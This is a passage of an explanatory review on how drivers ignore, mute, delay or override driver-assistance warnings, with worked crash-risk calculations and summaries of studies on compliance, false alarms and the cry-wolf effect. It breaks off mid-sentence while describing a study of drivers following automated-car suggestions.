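# When drivers disregard automated driving advice: how often it happens and what it does to road safety

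## What assistance systems ask of drivers, and the ways drivers disregard it

Driver assistance systems use sensors to observe a car's surroundings and help with the driving. Some only sound a warning. Others brake, hold the car to a speed limit, or steer and control speed for long stretches while the driver supervises. *Advanced driver assistance systems* (Cleij, 2021), a review for the European Commission, found some form of them in every new car model. Most of these systems need the driver to do something, such as brake, slow down or look up, and drivers often respond late, only partly or not at all. Disregard means any failure, deliberate or not, to follow a system's advice fully and on time.

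A driver can disregard three assistance systems on an ordinary drive to work and still arrive without incident. On a country road with faded edge lines, the lane warning buzzes at every bend, and the driver mutes it after the third buzz. On the main road, a speed limiter cuts the engine's power at 80 km/h, but the driver presses the accelerator further and speeds up to 95 to pass a tractor. On the motorway, the driver switches on the steering and speed control and lets go of the wheel to unwrap a sandwich. A small grey icon of two hands on a wheel appears on the screen, but the driver nudges the wheel only after a tone sounds some fifteen seconds later.

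These acts have little in common. Muting the lane warning also silenced every later warning, including the good ones. Overriding the speed limiter with the accelerator was deliberate and brief, and European law requires carmakers to let drivers do this. The late nudge could have been deliberate or a moment's inattention, and the car's records would look the same either way.

### Five kinds of request

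Hazard warnings are the most urgent. Forward collision warning alerts the driver to obstacles far ahead, and cross-traffic alert warns of vehicles coming from the side as the car backs out of a parking space. Blind spot monitoring turns on a light near the mirror when a vehicle is beside the car, and adds a sound if the driver indicates towards it. The right response may be to brake, steer or just wait.

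Speed and manoeuvre advice usually leaves drivers more time. The main example is intelligent speed assistance (ISA), which compares the car's speed with the limit. Cleij sorts ISA by how strongly it intervenes: some versions warn with a sound or a light, some stiffen the accelerator pedal above the limit, and some prevent the car from exceeding the limit. The limit may be the posted one or one adjusted for weather, traffic, a sharp curve or roadworks.

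Attention reminders appear when a partially automated car detects that the driver has let go of the wheel or looked away, and they usually escalate if the driver doesn't respond. Some cars eventually slow down and impose a lockout, which prevents the driver from using the automation for a period, often the rest of the trip.

A car issues a takeover request when its automation is about to stop and the person in the driver's seat needs to resume driving. If nobody responds, the car needs a way to end the trip safely. *Simulation-based Testing of Foreseeable Misuse by the Driver* (Patel, Jung and Cakir, 2025) models a design in which the car keeps to its lane with reduced functions and then stops at the side of the road.

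Finally, some systems brake or steer by themselves, but the driver can overrule them. Automatic emergency braking (AEB) brakes when a collision is imminent, and lane keeping assistance steers the car back between the lines. An override is any action by pedal, steering or switch that cancels or overrules what the system is doing. Its effect depends on the car. *Despite warnings, many people treat partially automated vehicles as self-driving* (2022), a survey report from the American Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), states that a tug on the wheel ends lane centring in Tesla's Autopilot, suspends it in Cadillac's Super Cruise until the driver stops steering, and leaves it on in Nissan's ProPILOT Assist.

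### Who has to watch the road

How much a missed alert matters depends on who was supposed to be watching. The usual reference is SAE International's engineering standard, *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), which defines levels from 0 (no automation) to 5 (full automation). The important boundary is between Levels 2 and 3. At Level 2 (partial automation), the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver must supervise at all times. At Level 3 (conditional automation), the car drives without supervision under set conditions, but the person in the driver's seat must still drive "when the feature requests", according to a chart by SAE International (2021). Levels 4 and 5 never require anyone to take over. Warnings and AEB act only for a moment, so they don't change the driver's role.

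A Level 3 user therefore needs only what the standard calls receptivity, the ability to turn attention reliably to an alert, while a Level 2 driver has to notice trouble without one. So a Level 2 driver who ignores an attention reminder has usually failed both to supervise and to respond, whereas a Level 3 user who misses a takeover request may only have failed to respond.

According to SAE International, someone who stops monitoring the road under adaptive cruise control is still the driver. For Level 2 systems, *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), from the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), likewise keeps the driver responsible, even for manoeuvres that the system starts. That provision is about to matter more, because *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules* (2026), from the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), reports that UNECE delegates endorsed rules allowing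 such cars to overtake without the driver's confirmation, and with hands off the wheel on motorways. Drivers would have less to do but would still have to watch the road as closely as before.

### Six forms of disregard

| Form | Example | What a vehicle log would contain |
|---|---|---|
| Switched off | The driver mutes the lane warning | One switch event, then no warnings |
| Unnoticed | An icon lights up while the driver looks at a phone | An alert and no response |
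| Ignored | The driver hears a speed warning and carries on | An alert and no response |
| Late | The driver waits for the tone before touching the wheel | An alert and a response some seconds later |
| Partial | The driver slows from 65 to 55 km/h in a 50 zone | A response that falls short |
| Overruled | The driver presses through a speed limiter | Pedal or steering input against the system |

The recorded data can look the same whether a driver missed an alert or ignored it, but the two cases call for different remedies. Adding a sound may help when the driver could not see the alert. It will do less to influence a driver who has already decided against the advice.

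Partial responses to reminders are hard to spot because the car can register them as full ones. *Finding windows of opportunity* (Mueller, Gershon and colleagues, 2024) followed 14 people for a month in Tesla Model 3 cars, which detected hands on the wheel by the turning force on it. Drivers silenced 14% of the reminders by rolling a thumbwheel on the steering wheel, and 3% by nudging the wheel with a knee or another body part. The car accepted both responses, although neither required the driver to look at the road.

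Overruling is a special case because the driver may be right. SAE's example of proper supervision is a driver who overrides adaptive cruise control by braking after noticing that it is not keeping its distance in a bend. Drivers can also have good reasons to switch a system off. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2019/2144* (2019) requires that drivers be able to switch ISA off because, according to its preamble, bad weather or conflicting road markings can produce false warnings. Under the rules described in ETSC's *Intelligent Speed Assistance specifications officially published*, the driver can turn the system off only for the current journey.

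### Four causes

If a driver's hands are still off the wheel sixteen seconds into a reminder, the driver may be keeping them off on purpose, may be lost in thought, may believe that the car needs no help, or may have fainted.

Traffic psychologists have long separated deliberate acts from mistakes. *Driving errors, driving violations and accident involvement*, a survey of over 1,600 drivers, distinguished three kinds of behaviour: deliberate departures from safe practice (violations), errors of judgement or observation, and absent-minded lapses. Only violations predicted involvement in crashes. The survey covered ordinary driving and relied on self-reports, so it is only weak evidence about assistance systems. Still, it is a reason to treat muting a warning differently from missing one.

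Drivers who misunderstand a system may be attentive and well-meaning and still do the wrong thing. In the IIHS survey of about 600 regular users of three Level 2 systems, 53% of Super Cruise owners and 42% of Autopilot owners were comfortable treating their cars as fully self-driving, compared with 12% of ProPILOT owners. Drivers who believe their car can drive itself may see a reminder to hold the wheel as a formality.

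Physical incapacity covers sleep, illness and anything else that leaves the driver unable to respond. The car cannot reliably distinguish it from the other causes. The systems that UNECE regulates monitor the driver's hands, eyes or both, but according to the regulation they cannot directly assess whether the driver is mentally engaged. The regulation therefore requires the car, whatever the cause, to give distinct warnings and, if the driver does nothing, to come to a complete stop.

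### Compliance and reliance, misuse and disuse

*Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* (Meyer, 2004) distinguishes two responses to a warning system. Compliance is acting when the system gives an alert or advice, as when a driver sees the blind spot light and stays in lane. Reliance is not acting, or not checking, because the system is silent or in control, as when a driver sees no light and changes lanes without glancing over the shoulder.

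Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler, in *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance*, turned the two ideas into measurements. They started from a person's threshold, *c*, which is lower the more readily that person declares a danger. It comes from the share of real dangers the person reports (hits) and the share of harmless cases the person reports by mistake (false alarms):

*c* = −½ [*z*(hit rate) + *z*(false alarm rate)]

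Here *z* converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve. The two measures are then differences from the same person's behaviour with no system at all:

compliance = *c*(no system) − *c*(alert)

reliance = *c*(no alert) − *c*(no system)

Measuring compliance on the road also requires subtracting the drivers who would have braked anyway. They did not comply with the warning, even if they braked half a second after it.

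In principle, compliance should depend only on how often an alert is right, and reliance only on how often silence is right. Wiczorek and colleagues tested this on 60 students who searched blurred images for the digit 3 with the help of red and green cues. As predicted, compliance did not change when the "no threat" cue became more accurate. Reliance, however, disappeared when a quarter of the "threat" cues were false, even though the "no threat" cues were right 90% of the time. This screen task was very different from driving, but it suggests that compliance and reliance are distinct responses and that false alerts can still reduce reliance.

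Two older terms, misuse and disuse, describe what goes wrong. In their 1997 paper on automation in general, Parasuraman and Riley defined misuse as overreliance, which leads people to monitor badly, and disuse as neglect or underuse, which false alarms commonly cause. The motorway part of the opening drive does not fit on a single scale from too much trust to too little, because the driver relied too much on the steering and, in the same quarter of a minute, failed to comply with the reminder.

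Sources define "misuse" differently. In *Beep, Bleep, Oops!*, Oviedo-Trespalacios counts "non-use when beneficial" as a kind of misuse, while Parasuraman and Riley would call it disuse. ISO 21448, the safety standard that Patel and colleagues apply, defines misuse as any use that the manufacturer did not intend. A figure for "misuse" may therefore include or exclude drivers who switched a system off.

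### Why there is no single rate

Mueller and colleagues recorded 16 lockouts in a month of driving, and how common that seems depends on the denominator. Lockouts seem common when counted by driver, since 4 of the 14 people had at least one. But there were only 1.3 per 100 trips, 0.4 per 100 reminders, and about 1.3 per 1,000 miles on Autopilot. One person accounted for 12 of the 16, so none of these figures describes a typical driver. The trend also depends on which reminders are counted. Between the first week and the fourth, the rate of first-stage reminders per mile rose by 26%, while the rate of escalated ones fell by 64%.

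Per-alert response rates also miss drivers who have muted the system, because it no longer gives them alerts. If the drivers who find a warning most irritating switch it off, the response rate among the remaining drivers rises even though nobody has become more compliant. For ISA, European Union (2023) rules require manufacturers to report the average time between a driver switching the system on and switching it off. This measures how long drivers tolerate the system, but not what share of them give up on it.

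Reported rates depend as much on how they are measured as on the denominator. About 40% of the Autopilot and Super Cruise owners in the IIHS survey said that their system had at some point switched off and would not restart, but some of them had mistaken a brief suspension for a lockout. The question also covered their whole time with the car, so the figure cannot be compared with a one-month count.

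Vehicle logs don't rely on drivers' memory, but they miss context. In Mueller's study, video showed that drivers already had at least one hand on the wheel before 52% of the first-stage reminders for which hand position was visible. A log alone would have recorded all of these as hands off. Video also has gaps, caused by darkness and sunglasses among other things. Glance data were missing for about a third of the first-stage reminders and for 11 of the 16 lockouts, so they were least complete for the most serious events.

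Overrides raise the same difficulty on a larger scale. Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, collected 16,446 takeovers from 364 people in ordinary driving. Reviewers manually removed turns, lane changes, stops at red lights and unclear cases, which left 6,206. The count is therefore more than two and a half times as high if the removed cases, such as taking the wheel to leave the motorway, are treated as overrides. The timing of a takeover is also hard to define. In 65.6% of the takeovers that involved braking or steering, the driver acted before the log recorded the automation as disengaged.

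Researchers can fully control what the driver sees in a simulator, but people may behave better there than on real roads. One participant in *Lessons in Cooperation* (2024), a simulator study of real-time driving advice, disliked the recommendations and predicted following them for two minutes on a real road, then ignoring them.

Counting per crash uses yet another population. If drivers had ignored an alert before half of the crashes in a set, that would not show how risky it is to ignore alerts, because the count leaves out ignored alerts that did not lead to a crash. The result also depends on which crashes are counted. UNECE's definition of a safety-critical occurrence includes any collision with the system in "On" mode that deploys an airbag or injures someone badly enough to need medical help. "On" includes standby, so the count can include crashes in which the system was not steering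 or braking.

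## How disregarded advice changes the chance of a crash

To measure the harm from disregarded advice, researchers must compare the crashes that happened with those that would have happened if the same drivers had followed the advice or never received any. They can't observe the second group, so they have to estimate it.

The formula below is a simplified illustration, not a published method, and its inputs are invented. Let R₀ be the number of crashes that would happen without the system. With the system,

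crashes = R₀(1 − *u·d·n·c·e*) + F

where

- *u* is the share of driving with the system on
- *d* is the share of hazards that the system detects
- *n* is the share of the resulting alerts that drivers notice
- *c* is the share of noticed alerts that drivers act on in time
- *e* is the share of those actions that avert the crash
- F is the number of crashes that drivers cause by responding to wrong alerts.

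Different forms of disregard lower different factors. Drivers who mute a warning lower *u*, and drivers who miss it while looking at a phone lower *n*. Drivers who ignore the warning, overrule it or respond too late lower *c*. A driver who responds on time but brakes too gently lowers *e*.

Suppose that R₀ is 1,000, *u* is 0.8, *d* and *n* are 0.9, *c* is 0.7, *e* is 0.8 and F is zero. The system then prevents 363 crashes and 637 remain. It prevents little more than a third of the crashes, even though each of the five factors is at least 0.7, because the factors are multiplied together.

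| Case | Inputs changed | Crashes |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | None | 637 |
| Drivers act on fewer alerts | *c* = 0.5 | 741 |
| The system is always on | *u* = 1 | 546 |
| Drivers act on every alert they notice | *c* = 1 | 482 |
| Always on, but drivers act on fewer alerts | *u* = 1, *c* = 0.5 | 676 |

The last row shows why preventing drivers from switching a warning off may not help. Drivers who would have muted it may ignore it instead. With these numbers, keeping the system on all the time helps only if drivers still act on more than 56% of the alerts they notice.

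Setting F to zero makes the system look safer than it is. A driver who brakes hard for an obstacle that isn't there may cause a rear-end crash, and 50 such crashes would raise the starting figure from 637 to 687. F also tends to rise with *c*, because drivers who follow more alerts also follow more false ones.

### What a late response costs

Suppose a car is travelling at 100 km/h when a warning sounds for a stationary obstacle 80 m ahead. The driver takes *t* seconds to start braking and then slows at 8 m/s², which is hard braking on a dry road. The impact speed is

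*v* = √[*v*₀² − 2*k*(*D* − *v*₀*t*)]

where *v*₀ is the initial speed, *k* is the deceleration and *D* is the distance to the obstacle. If the expression under the root is zero or negative, the car stops in time.

| Delay before braking | Distance covered before braking | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 s | 28 m | Stops about 4 m short |
| 1.5 s | 42 m | Hits at about 45 km/h |
| 2.0 s | 56 m | Hits at about 70 km/h |
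| 2.5 s | 69 m | Hits at about 88 km/h |
| No braking | 80 m | Hits at 100 km/h |

The car needs 48 m to stop once the driver brakes, so the longest safe delay is 1.14 seconds. A driver who brakes a tenth of a second later than that hits the obstacle at 24 km/h. The impact speed is this high because a braking car loses much of its speed in the last few metres before it stops, and the late driver hits the obstacle before covering them.

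A late response is still much better than none. A car that hits at 45 km/h has about a fifth of the kinetic energy of one that hits at 100 km/h, although the formula counts each as one crash. Braking early but weakly can be worse than braking late and hard. If the driver brakes after one second but only at 5 m/s², the car hits at about 57 km/h instead of 45.

Speed also determines how long a driver can wait and still stop in time. At 70 km/h, the same driver could wait 2.9 seconds. Someone who has already disregarded advice to slow down therefore has much less time to respond to a collision warning.

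A one-second delay also appears in regulation. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) set out tests for collision warnings and AEB in *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024). In one group of tests, manual braking begins 1.0 ± 0.1 seconds after the warning. With a stopped car ahead, these tests cover speeds of 70 to 100 km/h, while those without manual braking go up to only 80 km/h. Between 80 and 100 km/h, a car can therefore pass by avoiding the collision with the help of a driver who responds within about a second. The standard is due to apply from September 2029, but NHTSA has proposed delaying it to September 2031, according to *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* (Perez, 2026).

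The effect of delay is more gradual across many drivers and situations. Gordon, Sardar and colleagues (2010), in *Advanced Crash Avoidance Technologies (ACAT) Program*, simulated about 15,000 driving situations to estimate the benefit of a Volvo lane departure warning. The simulated drivers usually responded 0.4 to 0.8 seconds after the alert, and the warning prevented 47% of the relevant crashes. Adding a tenth of a second to every response reduced this to 44%. The drop is modest because many of the simulated drivers had time to spare and many others would have crashed even without the extra delay.

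### When overriding helps

The formula treats every failure to act on an alert about a real hazard as a loss, but some advice is wrong. Let *p* be the probability that a piece of advice is right. Drivers override right advice at rate *a* and wrong advice at rate *b*, and whenever they override wrong advice, they do the right thing instead. Drivers who always obey make errors at a rate of 1 − *p*. Drivers who sometimes override make errors at a rate of *pa* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *b*), which is lower only if

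(1 − *p*)*b* > *pa*

The left side is the share of cases in which overriding corrects an error, and the right side is the share in which it introduces one.

Suppose drivers judge advice well, overriding 10% of right advice and 80% of wrong advice. If the advice is right 95% of the time, overriding raises their error rate from 5% to 10.5%. If it is right 80% of the time, overriding lowers the rate from 20% to 12%. With this level of judgement, overriding reduces errors only when the advice is right less than about 89% of the time.

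Whether disregarding advice makes drivers safer depends largely on how well they can tell right advice from wrong. If they override both at the same rate, they are safer only when the advice is wrong more than half the time. If the advice is right 99% of the time, they have to be more than 99 times as likely to override wrong advice as right advice. Few drivers could do that in the second or two they have after a collision warning.

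The two errors rarely cost the same. Let *L*w be the cost of following wrong advice and *L*r the cost of overriding right advice. Overriding then reduces the expected cost only if

(1 − *p*)*b·L*w > *pa·L*r

It can make sense to question a fairly reliable lane-change suggestion but obey a less reliable collision warning, because the mistakes have different consequences. Rejecting a good lane-change suggestion delays the driver by a few seconds, while following a bad one could mean hitting the car alongside. If the suggestions are right 95% of the time and the override rates are the same as before, overriding does more good than harm once following wrong advice is more than about 2.4 times as harmful as rejecting right advice. With collision warnings, rejecting right advice is usually the worse mistake, since it can mean a crash, while obeying a wrong warning often means no more than needless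 braking. Even if the warnings are right only 80% of the time, overriding does more harm than good once ignoring right advice is more than twice as harmful as obeying wrong advice.

### Why average compliance misleads

So far *c* has been a single number for all drivers. Suppose instead that 80% of drivers have half of the crashes and comply 90% of the time, while the other 20% have the other half and comply 20% of the time. Each driver in the smaller group has four times the crash risk of a driver in the larger one.

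Average compliance per driver is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 76%. Weighted by crashes, it is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2, or 55%. The risk formula should use the crash-weighted figure, because the system can only prevent crashes among drivers who would otherwise have them. With the other inputs unchanged, the system would prevent 394 crashes at 76% compliance and 285 at 55%, so using the per-driver average would overstate the benefit by more than a third.

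In general,

crash-weighted compliance = average compliance + covariance(compliance, relative risk)

where a driver's relative risk is that driver's crash rate divided by the average. If riskier drivers comply less, the covariance is negative (here it is −0.21) and the plain average is too high.

There is some evidence of this pattern for intelligent speed assistance (ISA). In *Would those who need ISA use it*, drivers with a voluntary system used it for about half of their driving time, and in the on-road part of the research, those who said they enjoyed speeding were less likely to use it. In a later American survey, reported by the trade outlet Digital Dealer, frequent speeders were 20% less likely than other drivers to find ISA acceptable, but about equally likely to say they would leave it on. The on-road result deserves more weight because it is based on what drivers did rather than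 what they expected to do. Neither result shows how much crash risk differs between drivers who use ISA and those who don't, since enjoying speed is only a rough guide to that risk.

Averages over alerts can mislead in the opposite direction. Gordon and colleagues cite a field test in which reviewers examined a sample of lane departure alerts and removed the 17% that were false and the 33% that accompanied lane changes. Drivers moved back towards the centre of the lane within six seconds after 48% of the remaining alerts.

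Gordon and colleagues explain why setting *c* at about 0.5 could be wrong. An attentive driver may cut the inside of a bend on purpose, or drift onto a paved shoulder while watching for parked vehicles, and have no reason to correct. A distracted driver who looks up at the alert may be readier to respond. If so, compliance is higher when it can prevent a crash, and 48% is too low. However, distracted drivers in the team's simulator study were often slow to resume steering.

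### How published estimates handle disregard

NHTSA has used a similar calculation for crash warnings. Najm, in *Estimation of Target Crashes and Safety Benefits*, a presentation on the agency's methods, divides crashes by what happened just before them, such as a car drifting off the road or the car ahead braking. For each situation, the method multiplies the number of crashes by the system's effectiveness, then adds up the results. Effectiveness is

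1 − exposure ratio × prevention ratio

The exposure ratio compares how often drivers get into the dangerous situation with and without the system. The prevention ratio compares how likely they are, with and without the system, to crash once in that situation.

If F is zero, the prevention ratio corresponds to 1 − *udnce* in the illustration. The illustration holds R₀ fixed, so it has no counterpart to the exposure ratio, which could matter a lot. If drivers learn from a lane warning to keep to the centre and drift 10% less often, the 637 crashes fall to 573. If they trust the warning enough to look away more and drift 10% more often, crashes rise to 701, so even a driver who follows every alert may be less safe than the prevention ratio suggests.

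The estimate by Gordon and colleagues is closer to the illustration because it includes separate terms for delay and compliance:

B = B₀ × A₁ × A₂ × A₃

B₀ is the raw benefit from the simulations, 47%, or 85,000 of about 181,000 US crashes a year in which a car drifts out of its lane. A₁ is availability, which was 0.67 because the camera could not always read the lane markings, especially on wet roads at night, and the warning worked only above 40 mph. Multiplying by A₁ reduced the benefit to 32%.

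The other two factors describe the driver. A₂ is 1 − 0.61*T*, where *T* is the extra delay in seconds, and the team tried delays of up to 0.3 seconds. A₃ covers both leaving the system on and responding to it, so it combines *u* and *c*. The team had no objective data for A₃, so they tried 100% and 50%. The final estimate was a reduction of 13% to 31%, and the spread comes entirely from assumptions about drivers. Halving compliance alone would lower the estimate from 32% to 16%, and the longest delay alone would lower it to about 26%.

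Gordon and colleagues also assumed that a warning was at worst neutral, which amounts to setting F at zero, and that drivers did not change their habits. They compared their result with a 2007 analysis by Wilson and colleagues, who estimated a reduction of 10% to 60% from a field test of another lane departure system. Wilson and colleagues instead measured how often drivers got into conflicts and assumed that the warning did nothing to stop a conflict from becoming a crash. The two ranges overlap, but this is weak support for either, because one is based on the prevention ratio and the other on the exposure ratio.

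Long-range forecasts depend even more on what drivers will do. In *Examining the Safety Benefits of Partial Vehicle Automation Technologies*, Naumann, Kreuger and colleagues (2023) estimated how many US crashes driver assistance would prevent by 2050. For each type of crash that a system could prevent, they multiplied the system's effectiveness in good conditions by a reduction for hazards such as darkness or ice, and by the probability that the system was in use. For warnings, "in use" meant that the system was on and the driver was responsive.

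The team set the probability that a driver leaves a warning on and responds to it at 0.20 for lane departure warnings and 0.80 for other warnings in 2017, with both rising to 0.90 by 2050. It also assumed that a lane departure warning in use would prevent every lane-departure crash of a preventable kind in good conditions. The share of these crashes prevented therefore rises from 20% to 90% solely because more drivers leave the warning on and respond. This increase reflects the team's judgement about how the technology will mature, not a measured trend in driver behaviour.

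In the main forecast, driver assistance prevents 33% of road deaths in 2050, compared with 22% if uptake and use are low and 38% if they are high. Disregard can't explain all of that difference, because the scenarios also vary how quickly people acquire the technology. Within each set of systems, Naumann and colleagues assumed that careful and risky drivers were equally likely to use the technology, so the forecast doesn't include the selection effect. They also left out crashes that a system makes less severe but doesn't prevent, which would make the forecast too low.

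Estimates for automatic braking can partly avoid the problem, because the car can brake without a response from the driver. In *Estimation of Potential Safety Benefits for Pedestrian Crash Avoidance/Mitigation Systems*, Yanagisawa, Azeredo and colleagues counted only crashes in which the driver hadn't tried to avoid the pedestrian, so they didn't have to predict how the driver's braking or steering would combine with the car's. Drivers can switch off or override some systems, so such estimates still depend partly on *u* and *c*.

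The choice of R₀ also affects how large a benefit looks. *Extension of the Honda-DRI Safety Impact Methodology* (Van Auken, Zellner and colleagues, 2011) estimated that a Honda collision-mitigation braking system would prevent 8.3% of all police-reported crashes and 3.7% of the deaths in them. These figures are not directly comparable with the 13% to 31% for Volvo's lane warning, which covers only crashes that began with a drift out of lane.

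All the simulated estimates that include a driver's response need a model of what people do in the last seconds before a crash. *Counterfactual simulations applied to SHRP2 crashes* (2017) describes these driver models as still relatively immature, and most of the other models the simulations need, such as vehicle and sensor models, as relatively mature. The parts of the calculation that represent drivers disregarding advice are therefore among the least certain.

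Researchers can compare the crash rates of cars with and without a system, which avoids modelling drivers but requires a measure of how much each group drives. MITRE (2025), an American research organisation, used mileage data to validate a shortcut called quasi-induced exposure, which uses crashes where another vehicle hits the car from behind as a substitute for distance driven. Comparing crash rates captures the effect of every form of disregard without measuring any of them, but it cannot separate that effect from the effect of the system's own faults. In the illustration, 741 crashes remain whether drivers act on half of the alerts and 80% of their actions work, or they act on 80% of the alerts and half of their actions work. Better compliance could prevent many more crashes in the first case than in the second, even though the crash rates are identical.

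## Why drivers disregard advice

Hazards are so rare in ordinary driving that even a very accurate system can give mostly false warnings. Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba (1997), in *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems*, traced the problem to this low base rate. For example, a system might detect 99% of hazards and give a false warning in 1% of safe situations. If one situation in 1,000 is hazardous, then in 100,000 situations the system would correctly warn of 99 of the 100 hazards and give 999 false warnings in the 99,900 safe situations. Only 99 of its 1,098 warnings, or about 9%, would be true.

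Detecting more hazards would hardly increase the share of alerts that are correct. Even a system that caught all 100 hazards would be right in only 9.1% of its alerts. Reducing false alarms would increase that share a lot, but with the same sensors, the designer can only do this by requiring stronger evidence before the alert sounds, which makes the system miss more hazards.

Signal detection theory measures how well a system separates hazards from safe situations:

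*d*′ = *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false alarm rate)

As before, *z* is a position on the normal curve. For the system above, *d*′ is 4.65. The table shows what happens if the designer moves the alert threshold while *d*′ stays the same.

| False alarm rate | Hazards detected, out of 100 | False alarms | Share of alerts that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 99.9 | 4,995 | 2% |
| 1% | 99 | 999 | 9% |
| 0.1% | 94 | 100 | 49% |
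| 0.01% | 82 | 10 | 89% |

Designers usually set the alert threshold low because they assume that a missed hazard is worse than a false alarm. In *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display*, Wickens and Colcombe found some support for this. Student pilots did a task resembling flight control while watching a display for aircraft on a collision course, helped by alerts that were right 75% of the time. When false alarms outnumbered misses by four to one, the pilots complied less with the alerts than when the two were equally common, but they did better at the flying task and judged conflicts more accurately. However, more than half of the aircraft were on a collision course, so about 72% of the alerts were true even at the low threshold. Hazards are much rarer in driving, so a car with the same threshold would give a far higher share of false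 alarms.

Drivers on real roads hear a mixture of valid and false alarms. Lees and Lee (2007), in *The influence of distraction and driving context on driver response*, cite a field test in which 66 drivers received about one collision warning and 0.45 false alarms per 100 miles. Kass, in *Unnecessary alarms*, reports that about half of the forward collision alarms in naturalistic driving studies were nuisance alarms, meaning the system worked as designed but drivers responded little or not at all. Because that definition includes a weak response, the figure doesn't show whether drivers were right to ignore the alarms.

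### The cry wolf effect

People who have heard many false alarms respond less often, or more slowly, to true ones. Psychologists call this the cry wolf effect. Compliance tends to fall with each false alarm and recover after a true one, but when only 9% of alerts are true, a driver hears about ten false alarms for each true one.

Ignoring such a system completely would still be a mistake, because a crash is far more than ten times as harmful as braking needlessly. The driver should at least look up, which takes almost no effort. But no hazard follows 91% of the alerts, so drivers learn from experience to ignore them.

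Drivers seem more likely to respond to an alert when they can see a reason for it. Lees and Lee had 64 people drive in a simulator for about 27 minutes. One group had no warnings and another had only accurate ones. In the other two groups, only 5 of the 17 alerts were accurate. One of these groups also got 12 nuisance alarms, each set off by something visible but harmless, such as a parking car adjusting its position. The other got 12 false alarms, which sounded 100 m before or after such an event and so seemed random. Drivers braked after 82% of the nuisance alarms and 35% of the false ones.

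Those two figures overstate the difference in compliance, because drivers without any warnings also braked at the visible events, though less often. Drivers' responses in later conflicts that did require action are better evidence. Drivers who had heard nuisance alarms braked more often than any other group. Those who had heard false alarms behaved much like the group with no system, slowing down less and swerving more than drivers with accurate warnings. On a five-point scale, average trust was 3.8 with nuisance alarms, 3.3 with accurate alerts and 2.5 with false alarms. Lees and Lee's explanation is that nuisance alarms, unlike false alarms, help drivers understand what triggers the system.

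Naujoks, Kiesel and Neukum (2016), in *Cooperative warning systems*, found a similar pattern among 80 simulator drivers whose cars warned them about road users hidden from view. Compliance fell when 8 of the 20 warnings were false alarms, but not when 8 were nuisance alarms. False alarms reduced compliance when a tone accompanied the picture projected in front of the driver, but had no measurable effect when the picture appeared alone.

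The advantage of nuisance alarms is not settled. Naujoks and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by Cotté and colleagues in which both kinds of wrong alert reduced compliance. Half an hour in a simulator is also too short to show whether drivers tire of nuisance alarms, and surveys of car owners suggest many find their cars' warnings annoying.

In both simulator studies, the cry wolf effect reduced the benefit of warnings, but even unreliable warnings were better than none. In the study by Naujoks and colleagues, every group with warnings braked earlier and had fewer near misses than the group without them. In Lees and Lee's study, distracted drivers with the false-alarm system lifted off the accelerator sooner than distracted drivers with no system.

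Drivers also check warnings against what they can see. Bauder, Paula and colleagues (2024), in *Influences of Vehicle Communication on Human Driving Reactions*, warned half of their 32 simulator drivers about a broken-down car hidden around a bend, 250 m ahead. Almost 70% of those drivers braked at the warning, and about a fifth did nothing. The warned group passed the car at a median of 57 km/h, compared with 85 km/h for the others. Later, all 32 drivers received a false warning that the car in front, which they could see, was braking hard. About 6% braked, and more than two-thirds only lifted off the accelerator. The drivers complied more when they couldn't check the warning. Such warnings are the most useful when they are true, but drivers can't quickly tell when they are false.

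### Early warnings and false ones

A warning can also come at the wrong moment. *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* (Song and Wolfe, 2026) compared mistimed warnings with false ones in two experiments.

In the first, 46 drivers watched dashcam clips lasting one to five seconds. Every clip contained a hazard, and the drivers pressed a key to show whether it was on the left or the right. In some clips, three short beeps started 500 or 250 milliseconds before the hazard began, just as it began, or 100 milliseconds after. Drivers responded faster with beeps at any of these times than without them. On average, they responded 77 milliseconds after the hazard began when the beeps started half a second early, and 289 milliseconds after it began when the beeps started with it. Compared with no beeps, the earliest beeps shortened response times by about 400 milliseconds, which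 is 11 m of travel at 100 km/h, and reduced accuracy by only about 3%.

Another 48 drivers took part in the second experiment, in which half of the clips contained no hazard, so the beeps could be false alarms. The beeps were right 80% of the time for one group and 50% for the other. True beeps no longer helped either group detect hazards faster or more accurately. A statistical comparison favoured no effect over some effect by about 12 to 1 for speed and 19 to 1 for accuracy.

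False alarms may not be the whole explanation, because in the second experiment hazards were also half as common and drivers had to decide whether there was a hazard before locating it. Their average response time rose from 0.28 to 1.67 seconds. They also detected most hazards without help, so the beeps had little room to improve detection.

The number of false alarms may matter as well as the proportion of alarms that are false. Every driver in the second experiment heard at least 20 false alarms in one session, whereas several earlier simulator studies that found a benefit from imperfect warnings used eight or fewer. Song and Wolfe suggest that drivers may tolerate a limited number before they stop listening. At the rate in the field test that Lees and Lee cite, a driver would travel about 4,400 miles before hearing 20 false alarms. It is also unusual that the two groups were equally indifferent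 to the alarms. Song and Wolfe contrast this with earlier work, including *Alarm mistrust in automobiles* (Bliss and Acton, 2003), in which drivers performed better when alarms were more reliable.

### Following an automated car's suggestions

Drivers have almost no time to think after a collision warning, but they may have several seconds to consider a suggestion from an automated car. In *Actual Achieved Gain and Optimal Perceived Gain*, Zhang, Hong and colleagues (2025) studied how people use that time in three tasks: deciding whether to avoid a possible collision at a junction, whether to overtake a slow vehicle, and whether to take a shorter or longer route.

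First, 315 people rated in a questionnaire what they would gain or lose from each combination of suggestion and choice, on a scale from −10 to 10, assuming the system was always right. Then 54 people made 36 choices each in a driving simulation. Before each drive, a voice told them the system was 60%, 90% or 99% accurate. They later heard its suggestion and pressed a key, with no time limit. People followed more suggestions when the stated accuracy was higher, and the follow rate rose clearly between 60% and 90%, but it was always below the stated accuracy.

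Zhang and colleagues model the decision as a weighing of gains and losses. If *p* is the system's accuracy and *G* is the average rating, then

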